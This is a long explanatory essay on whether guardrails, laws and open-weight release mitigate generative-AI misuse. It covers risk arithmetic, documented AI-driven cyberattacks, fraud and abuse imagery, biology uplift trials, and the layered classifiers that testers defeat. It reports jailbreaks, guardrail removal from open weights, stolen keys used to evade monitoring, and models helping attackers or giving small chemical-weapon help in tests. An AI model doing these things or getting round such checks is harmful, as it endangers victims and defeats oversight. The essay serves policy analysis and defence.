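# Do guardrails, regulation and open release leave the risks of generative AI unmitigated?

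## What does the claim say, and when is a risk mitigated?

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, audio, video, computer code or actions in response to instructions. Chatbots and image generators are familiar examples. Newer systems also work as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Each system is built around a model. Models differ mostly in their weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it.

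Developers offer their models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on computers that the developer or another company controls, and users reach it only through a service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. People loosely call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, points out that most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

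A guardrail is any measure built into a model or the service around it to prevent harmful output or use. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the GPT-4 era, lists the usual ones. Developers remove harmful material from the training data, fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious users, whom they can warn or ban. Filters, monitoring and bans depend on a company controlling access to the model, so they don't apply to someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine.

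Guardrails and laws have to deal with both deliberate misuse and accidental harm. Deliberate misuse is when someone uses a model intending harm, for example to commit fraud or find a way into a computer network. Accidental harm is harm that no user or developer intended, and it comes from a model's errors, its behaviour, or people relying on it too much.

### The argument

Critics who call these risks unmitigated reason roughly as follows.

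1. People can get round the guardrails on hosted models.
2. Laws come late, cover only part of the problem and stop at national borders.
3. Published weights carry a model's capabilities past both guardrails and laws, and nobody can recall them.
4. Openness does not make up for this, although its defenders offer it as a remedy, on the ground that outsiders can then scrutinise models and build defences with them.

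They conclude that no effective measure against the risks exists.

Much of this is common ground. Bengio and colleagues write that attacks on guardrails have become harder but still succeed at a high rate. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that the new voluntary US safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), California's SB-53, a law on the most advanced models, penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own safety framework. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already carries thousands of variants from which someone has deliberately removed every guardrail.

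The disputed premise is the one about openness. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026), for instance, argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones.

### Three meanings of "mitigated"

Even if all four premises are true, whether the conclusion follows depends on what "effective" means, or "mitigated", the word that policy documents prefer. There are three possible standards for mitigation: eliminating the harm, reducing it to a level people should tolerate, and reducing it at all. Someone who calls a risk unmitigated may have any of the three in mind.

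Few fields that manage serious danger try to eliminate it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give aviation as an example in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The US regulator accepts a small risk of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, but requires that they occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

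AI companies also speak of tolerable levels of risk. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, they agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with dangerous capabilities above a certain level until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Neither phrase includes a number, so people can easily disagree about whether a company has kept its commitment.

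Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* how a developer could supply the number. The developer picks a threshold, say an expected number of deaths per year, and must argue that its assistant, with guardrails in place, adds less harm than that. The argument can hold even if the guardrails can be broken. Testers try to defeat them, and the developer records how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It then estimates how many would-be attackers would spend that long. If getting past the guardrails takes longer than the model's help would save, most attackers gain nothing from trying.

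A much weaker standard counts a risk as mitigated if a measure reduces the harm at all, and many measures meet it. Clifford reports that OpenAI's safety work cut rule-breaking responses by 82% in GPT-4. The figure is old, and it illustrates the problem with this standard, because an 82% cut may be ample for one kind of harm and far too small for another.

The premises best support the claim that every measure sometimes fails. This counts against the risk having been eliminated, but strictly only if some attempts get past all the measures together. Such attempts are easy to imagine, since someone the law doesn't reach could use a downloaded model without guardrails. The claim doesn't settle whether the harm is tolerable, because "sometimes" could mean one attempt in two or one in a million, and a failure could produce an unpleasant picture or a power cut. It also doesn't show that the measures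 made no difference, since a measure that sometimes fails also sometimes works. For that conclusion, the critics would need to add that practically everyone whom a measure stops goes on to succeed some other way.

Critics have a good reply for the worst harms. Clifford argues that with a sufficiently powerful model, a single case of misuse, such as building a biological weapon, could be catastrophic. If even one success is too many, the tolerable level of risk is so close to zero that mitigating the risk hardly differs from eliminating it. It would be reasonable to accept a filter that lets some spam through, but not one that lets through the same share of attempts to cause a pandemic.

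### Putting the measures into one sum

A standard formula from risk management makes these distinctions easier to handle. Anterola and colleagues apply it to AI misuse in this form:

**Expected harm = the sum, over all routes to harm, of attempts × chance of success × severity**

A route is one way of causing harm, such as ransomware against small firms. Attempts are counted per year, and severity is the average harm from one success, in money or lives. The harm due to AI is the total minus the harm that the same routes would produce without it. The formula also works for many accidental harms if occasions of use replace attempts. Murray and colleagues, who use nearly the same formula, do not claim that it works for diffuse effects such as labour market disruption.

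AI can raise any of the three terms. Researchers call the improvement that it brings to a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools, uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents models of nine kinds of cyberattack, and in seven of them the estimated risk was higher when attackers used the AI of the time. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed, and none of them dominated. (The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.)

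Protective measures can also lower any of the terms. Identity checks reduce attempts, refusals reduce the chance of success, and backups or vaccines reduce severity. When an attack has several necessary steps, the chance of success is itself a product, because the attacker must get through all of them. Defence in depth applies this principle by using several protective layers, so that harm requires all of them to fail. Three layers that each let through a fifth of attempts would together let through 0.8%, provided that they fail independently. They may not, because a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's guardrails across a range of harmful requests, can defeat many seemingly separate obstacles at once.

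Risk also depends on how a developer releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a hosted model open to the public. The factor is lower if only vetted users get access, and it can rise above 1 for open weights. They applied this method to a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Keeping the added harm below a billion dollars a year would require reducing exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Every input is their own estimate and they call the result illustrative, so the 1.5% should not carry much weight. But the calculation does give an example of an explicit limit on tolerable harm.

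An example with invented numbers shows why the measures have to be judged together. Suppose that 1,000 people each make one attempt to misuse a hosted model, that the guardrails stop 95% of them, and that everyone who gets past the guardrails succeeds. Then 50 people succeed. Now suppose that 400 of the 1,000 switch to an equally capable open-weight model without guardrails. All 400 succeed, and so do 30 of the 600 who stay (5%), for a total of 430.

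| Invented case | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| No guardrails anywhere | 1,000 |
| Guardrails stop 95%, nobody switches | 50 |
| Guardrails stop 95%, 400 people switch | 430 |
| Guardrails stop 99%, 400 people switch | 406 |
| Guardrails stop 95%, 200 people switch | 240 |
| Guardrails stop 95%, 400 people switch, and a check outside the models stops half of the remaining attempts | 215 |
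| Guardrails stop 95%, all 1,000 switch | 1,000 |

The guardrails work equally well with 50 successes and with 430, and a test of the hosted model would give 95% in both cases. If people would tolerate 100 successes, the risk would count as mitigated with 50 but not with 430. Both cases would count as mitigated if any reduction were enough, and neither would if the risk had to be eliminated. The guardrails achieve nothing only if everybody switches, and the critics' conclusion would then hold in every sense of "unmitigated".

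The table also shows where further effort would help. Once 400 people have switched, improving the guardrails from 95% to 99% prevents only 24 more successes, while halving the number of switchers prevents 190. A check outside the models, such as DNA synthesis companies screening their orders, works on both groups because it doesn't depend on which model the attacker used.

Residual risk is what remains after all protective measures have been applied, which in this example is 430 successes multiplied by the severity of each. Marginal risk is what a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. If no comparable open-weight model existed before, the release raised the number of successes from 50 to 430, so its marginal risk is 380 successes multiplied by severity. If an equally capable model was already available and the 400 had already moved to it, releasing another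 adds almost no risk, but the residual risk is just as high.

So a low marginal risk doesn't mean that people are safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable at the time. In the invented example, ten releases that each drew away another 40 people would each add 38 successes, for the same total of 380.

The example is crude. Real attackers try again, and a guardrail that stops 95% of single attempts would let about 40% of people through within ten tries if each try were independent. Open-weight models may also be less capable than the best hosted ones, so fewer of the people who switch would succeed. But those who bother to switch are probably more determined. How many people actually switch is a difficult empirical question. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, a 2026 defence of open models, asks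 whether restricting access at one provider controls a capability at all, or only determines who has to look for it elsewhere.

Some companies have also recognized that they depend on one another to limit risk. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic substantially revised that policy on 24 February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic argues that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers, not just one.

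This arithmetic is correct, but it is a weaker reason for a company to relax its own guardrails than it sounds, because even after 400 people have left, the guardrails in the example still prevent 570 successes out of 1,000. Anterola and colleagues worry about this kind of reasoning because each company that weakens its conditions puts pressure on the others to match it.

### The main positions

The best-known case against open release dates from before 2025, when models were far less capable, so it belongs to the history of the debate. In *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI*, David Evan Harris (2023), a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, who had previously worked at Meta, called open-weight models "unsecured". He argued that they are the better choice for bad actors in almost all cases, because nobody can monitor their use or limit how much they produce, and users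 can remove the safety features and fine-tune the models for abuse. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, it cannot recall the copies, so each release imposes an irreversible risk on society. He granted that hosted models have flaws too, but said their developers can fix them as they are discovered.

Harris wanted governments to pause new releases of this kind until developers met a list of requirements. One was that removing the safety features should not be much cheaper than training a similar model from scratch. This amounts to a demand for tamper resistance, the effort needed to remove a guardrail or restore a removed capability by altering a model's weights. He also wanted developers to be liable for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen, and opposed any exemption for open models.

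Harris still thought some measures could work. He favoured thresholds that would spare models which pose no threat from the strictest rules, and he would have allowed the release of any model whose developer could show that people couldn't repurpose it for harm. He compared AI rules to seat belts. He thought watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-made content, would probably never be foolproof, but he wanted governments to require them. He therefore accepted much of the critics' third premise but rejected their conclusion. His standard was closer to keeping harm at a tolerable level than to eliminating it.

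In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), Eiras, Petrov and colleagues judged that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks, while conceding that developers cannot roll such models back or force users to update them. They disagreed with Harris most sharply over liability. They wanted the law to deal with improper use and not to hold developers responsible for it, unless the developers had built the model to encourage misuse. More recent defences of openness, including those from Brookings and the R Street Institute, rely heavily on arguments about competition with China.

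Bengio and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They describe current risk management techniques as "improving but insufficient". They acknowledge that open weights benefit research and people with few resources, but also that a release is irreversible. Because they expect some protections to fail, they stress using several layers, including measures outside the models that help societies absorb and recover from harm. They do not tell governments what to do about open weights. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* also looks for a middle way, but goes further by proposing that the degree of openness depend on how much safety a developer has demonstrated.

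## What deliberate misuse has been documented, and how much did AI add?

To calculate expected harm, investigators need to know how often attackers use AI, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They also need to know what the same people would have managed without AI, which is much harder to find out. For cyberattacks and abuse images, there are counts of known cases. For biological weapons, researchers have run trials comparing people with and without AI. Much of the evidence comes from companies that host models, so it covers hosted models better than open-weight ones.

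### Cyberattacks

The broadest count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online register of cyberattacks in which, according to published reports, the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. It lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026, each graded by the evidence that AI was used. It classes 146 as confirmed, meaning that the model provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says the attackers used AI and has evidence for it. In another 110, a security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are only suspected.

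| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI reportedly did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 |

The last column leaves out attacks in which AI only assisted a person. The share of attacks in which AI did more than assist a person rose from zero to 45% in two years.

Some of this increase may come from security firms and journalists looking harder for AI than they used to, but the register also misses attacks that nobody writes up. About 200 entries rely on a single independent publisher, so mistakes are hard to catch. The reports name the model in only 119 of the 289 cases, so it is impossible to work out what share of attackers used open-weight models.

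A company that hosts a model can see more, but only on its own service. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious hacking with its model, Claude. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, combining the threat the user posed, the model's capacity to help and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

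Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 accounts are not a random sample. Most users wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, while only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Those 6.5% scored nearly 10 points above the average. Claude graded users' technical skill from their prompts, and this grade correlated only weakly with the other parts of the score (r = 0.28).

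Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known single case. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a small number.

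People chose the targets, built the system that ran the operation and got past Claude's guardrails. Claude then surveyed the victims' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. People directed the final removal of the data, according to Guru and colleagues. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing passwords or presenting public information as a secret it had uncovered.

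The 80–90% figure is AI's share of the labour. That doesn't mean 80–90% of the harm depended on AI, because the state involved could presumably have hired hackers to do the same work more slowly.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes several operations that did more damage. A group whose methods match those of Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa. AI agents carried out much of the operation, from setting up the infrastructure to extracting the data, and people stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. When a security product recognised the group's malware, the agents rebuilt it. Defenders have long relied on forcing attackers to replace their tools,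 which used to slow the attackers down.

Criminals have used AI in similar ways. Anthropic also disrupted suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

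Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its best example is a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, who attacked European political parties and media and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A less clear-cut example is a group that targeted around 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates in China, but one member had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

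Anthropic sells AI, including to defenders, and has some interest in how people see these threats, but other investigators describe similar attacks. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' tools worked without human help but left conspicuous traces, because they gave up stealth for speed. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Microsoft linked an AI attack tool to a break-in at an internet provider, where the intruder planted hidden access points on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

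None of these cases has a control group, so the closest substitute is a comparison with how the same kinds of attackers worked before. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, and Anthropic notes that criminals were already searching the internet for ways in and selling what they stole. AI let them search more places, understand unfamiliar systems and move faster once inside. The evidence is therefore strongest that AI increases the number of attempts each attacker can make. It probably also raises the chance of success, at least for people with little skill, but nobody has measured by how much outside the laboratory.

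All of Anthropic's cases involve a hosted model, since Anthropic can't observe anything else. Several attackers ran some or all of their operations on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers, who also paid for it. One activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Identity checks on new users do little to stop attackers who use existing customers' keys.

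### Sexual images of children and of real adults

When a model generates sexual images of real people or of children, the output is itself the abusive material, so a guardrail failure leads directly to harm. Anyone with a model that will generate such images needs no further skill, whereas in hacking a model's output is one step towards the harm.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and assesses child sexual abuse material online, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The true number is higher, because these counts include only videos that its analysts came across and recognised as AI-made. Part of the increase reflects improvements in video models, since realistic AI video of any kind was still rare in early 2024.

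Open-weight models play a larger part here than in the documented cyberattacks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They draw partly on the foundation's work from 2024, so the finding doesn't cover the newest hosted systems. But the reason for it still holds. Users can fine-tune an open model for this purpose and share the result, out of reach of any company's filters and bans.

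People have misused hosted models as well as open-weight ones. Around the beginning of 2026, they made large numbers of sexual images of real women with Grok, the hosted chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. However, a company can tighten the guardrails on a hosted model after a scandal, unlike those on weights it has already released.

Abusive images of adults are harder to count than those of children. An analyst who sees a sexual image of a child knows that it is illegal in most countries. With an image of an adult, the analyst would have to know whether the person is real and whether they consented. Victims can say so, but only if they find out about the image.

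AI clearly adds a lot in this area. Editing a photograph into a convincing fake used to take time and practice, and faking a video took much more. Some offenders who now use AI would otherwise have shared existing material, which also harms the children in it, so not all the harm from the new images is additional. But a child whose ordinary photograph someone turns into abuse material is a new victim, and probably would not have been one without AI.

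### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud has the opposite problem, because most of the harm is visible but AI's part in it is not. A bank knows that a customer sent money to a criminal, but rarely whether a person or a model wrote the messages that persuaded the customer, who usually can't tell either. Any figure for losses due to AI therefore depends on guesses about which scams involved it.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes cases of criminals using AI, including a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. One Russian-speaking group automated account creation on financial exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity checks, and stored the accounts for later use. The group also ran fake verification pages where visitors completed a genuine identity check. It captured the results and used them to get into the visitors' accounts.

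In another case, a group that spoke Russian and Ukrainian lured customers by offering cheap access to Claude. It secretly sent their requests to a different model and stole their login details while they used the service. The group then sold the logins to other resellers, who supply people wanting to use Claude under someone else's name.

India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has warned that attackers are using AI assistance to take money more directly, by abusing trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). These attacks involve as much hacking as fraud, and the two are becoming difficult to separate.

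Most of these schemes existed before generative AI. AI reduces the work of running them, because one person can keep up many conversations or open many accounts at once. That suggests a rise in attempts, as with hacking. It is less certain whether each attempt has become more convincing, and the cases don't allow the comparison needed to find out. The Anthropic cases involve a hosted model, but many open-weight models can also write persuasive messages, which is an easy task.

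### Biological and chemical weapons

Documented cases in biology are rare and difficult to interpret. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that worried the company. In one case, the broadcaster WDBO reports, a scientist asked for help making a virus more harmful. Researchers sometimes do such work for legitimate reasons, and an AI company can see the conversation but not the laboratory.

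Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 operating a computer. In some tests, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapon development. The tests show a weakness in the guardrails but provide little evidence about whether the help would have made a difference.

#### Trials with novices

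Researchers have studied uplift more carefully in biology. The largest laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

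Participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

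The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but with so few successes they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore also pooled the results from all five tasks. In that analysis, AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of 2025 may have slightly reduced a novice's chances of success or more than doubled them, but a fivefold improvement looks very unlikely.

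That upper limit can be compared with forecasts from a survey that accompanied the trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, but it gives a rough idea of how large an uplift would change the overall danger.

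There were some signs that AI helped. People with AI did better at growing cells, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. The study gives the improvement as 4.16 times, which is a ratio of odds. AI systems also do well on their own. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. *ABC-Bench* (2026) measures longer tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading AI agents match or exceed human experts on it.

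| Task for novices | With AI | Internet only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Hong and colleagues |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% | Hong and colleagues |
| All on-screen tasks, adjusted average | over 17% | about 5% | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
| On-screen design of DNA fragments (mean score) | 0.778 | 0.167 | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
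| Long written virology task (mean score) | 0.534 | 0.582 | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |

#### Why the results differ

AI models can score well on tests and still give novices little help in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions and include everything the model needs. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which details matter, or recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, which suggests that a lack of access wasn't what held them back. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of it.

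Long procedures also dilute the effect of help with any one step. If, for example, a novice has a 60% chance of completing each step of a five-step procedure, the chance of finishing is about 8%. If AI raises the chance at one step to 90%, the chance of finishing rises only to about 12%. Among 77 people, that would mean nine successes instead of six, a difference that a trial of this size would probably not detect.

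*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the quality of the AI's advice, using participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task in the Active Site trial. Participants first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, then carry out the assembly by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so poor manual technique seemed to have stopped nearly four in five.

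But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had both the right pieces and the right method on their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the earlier rate. The people who chose correctly may have been more able in general, so the others might not have done as well at the bench. Still, many of the failures seem to have come from bad advice on a task that needs no laboratory skill.

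This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because newer models can give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect new trials could find more uplift, though they reanalysed an old trial rather than running a new one.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a finding that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only 30.6% on designing complete DNA assembly experiments, and it failed to solve 14 of 50 protocol tasks after ten attempts at each. The model usually had the necessary knowledge but made errors that an experienced biologist would routinely catch. A novice would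 be much less likely to catch them, so these errors protect more against misuse by novices than by trained scientists.

Researchers disagree about how much a lack of hands-on laboratory skill will continue to protect against misuse. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. They draw on about 60 years of laboratory experience between them and their co-authors. The cell-growing results partly support them, because over half of the novices without AI succeeded at a task that experts had expected to be hard. The very low completion rates for the whole sequence count against them, though a determined person could put in more than eight weeks of part-time work. Robots could also take over some of the handling. In a demonstration in *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote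 and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot.

Before launching its model Beam, the company Reflection tested whether it helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the result as one input for judging marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds beyond that of existing ones. It acknowledges that the trial was small, the results were not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Even a perfect trial of this design would not show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

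### Does modest harm so far mean that the risk is low?

Critics' warnings about cyberattacks and abuse images are already hard to answer by saying that the harm so far is modest. The same reply is a serious argument about mass-casualty attacks, where the fear rests on experiments and forecasts, but its strength depends on why the harm has been low.

Guardrails may be working. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have the strongest protections. A criminal group that tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model failed every time. But the stronger models were also newer, and some attackers may not have needed such capable models.

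The Active Site trial in biology is a rare test of what novices can do with models that run without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Almost all of the novices failed anyway, so those filters can't explain why untrained people failed with 2025 models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the leading hosted ones by 6 to 12 months. If so, models about as good as those in the trial are probably available to download by now.

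A second possibility is that few people have both the skill and the desire to carry out such an attack. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise predicts that the effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. If so, AI companies may be focusing on the wrong threats, and a commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) urges them to give attacks with conventional weapons about as much weight as chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

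The difference between cybercrime and bioterrorism fits this explanation well. Many people want to steal data for money, and their use of AI spread within a year, while very few want to start an epidemic. A lack of skill also limits misuse, but better models can make up for it, so this protection may shrink. A lack of intent doesn't depend on AI in the same way, but one person willing to use a catastrophic weapon may be enough to cause a disaster.

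The third possibility is poor detection. This is a good explanation for why hacking and fraud cases are missing from the record, especially those that involve downloaded models or stolen keys. It is a much weaker explanation for the lack of recorded mass-casualty attacks, because people would notice one. But they could miss failed attempts and early preparations, which would be the best warning of a later successful attack.

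Even if nothing is hidden, a few years without a disaster are weak evidence that one is unlikely. An attack with a 20% chance of happening each year has about a 50% chance of not happening in three years. The models have also changed so much that experience from 2024 is a poor guide to 2027. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophic scenarios that nobody has observed, as well as estimate probabilities for familiar ones.

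The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, October 2026) examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. A pre-mortem imagines that something has gone wrong and works out in advance how it could have happened. Its starting point is that AI developers and the government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now regard a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI as a credible concern. The study includes two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

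Recording predictions before an attack makes it harder for either side to claim afterwards that the attack confirmed what it had always said. But a prediction about how an attack will happen can be checked only if investigators can reconstruct the attack, including which model the attackers used and how they got it. For most of the cyberattacks reported so far, the model has not been publicly identified.

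## How well do guardrails hold on models that companies host?

A company that hosts a model has several chances to stop a harmful request, some before the model answers and some long afterwards.

### One request through the layers

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical hosted chatbot in which each request goes first to an input classifier, a smaller AI system that developers train to recognise dangerous content. If a user asks for help making a dangerous pathogen, the classifier can block the request before the model responds. But because it checks only the request, it can miss harm that becomes clear only in the answer.

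If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. A large model usually understands a conversation better than a small classifier does. But its training makes refusal only very likely, and the model can fail to refuse when a request is unlike anything in the training examples.

An output classifier then checks what the model writes. Anthropic's older version checked the answer without the question, and a passage can look innocent without that context. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the request and then uses it as context to check the answer as the model writes it.

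These classifiers judge one conversation at a time, while account monitoring covers many. Anthropic keeps data from Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, for 30 days, partly to catch abuse spread over many requests, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Monitoring often works too late, because the user may already have the answer when an analyst notices a pattern. It also has trouble with attackers who use a customer's stolen access key, as several did in the cases Anthropic has described.

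The last layer is suspension. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the company temporarily suspends a user who keeps making suspicious requests, then warns and finally bans them. A person reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. A ban does little if the user can open another account, so the example also includes identity checks. Companies can also restrict users without suspending them. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter rules to accounts it has assessed as higher risk.

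### What testers have found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) contains the longest public record of attempts to defeat these layers. The institute, a British government body, had by then evaluated more than 30 advanced models. Its testers pose as attackers, with the developers' cooperation. They found a universal jailbreak in every system whose guardrails they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without guardrails.

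The time this took an expert varied enormously:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | more than ten times as long |
| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the tester bypassed the older model's guardrails with a publicly known technique but had to invent a new one for the newer model. The two techniques had success rates of 98% and 89%.

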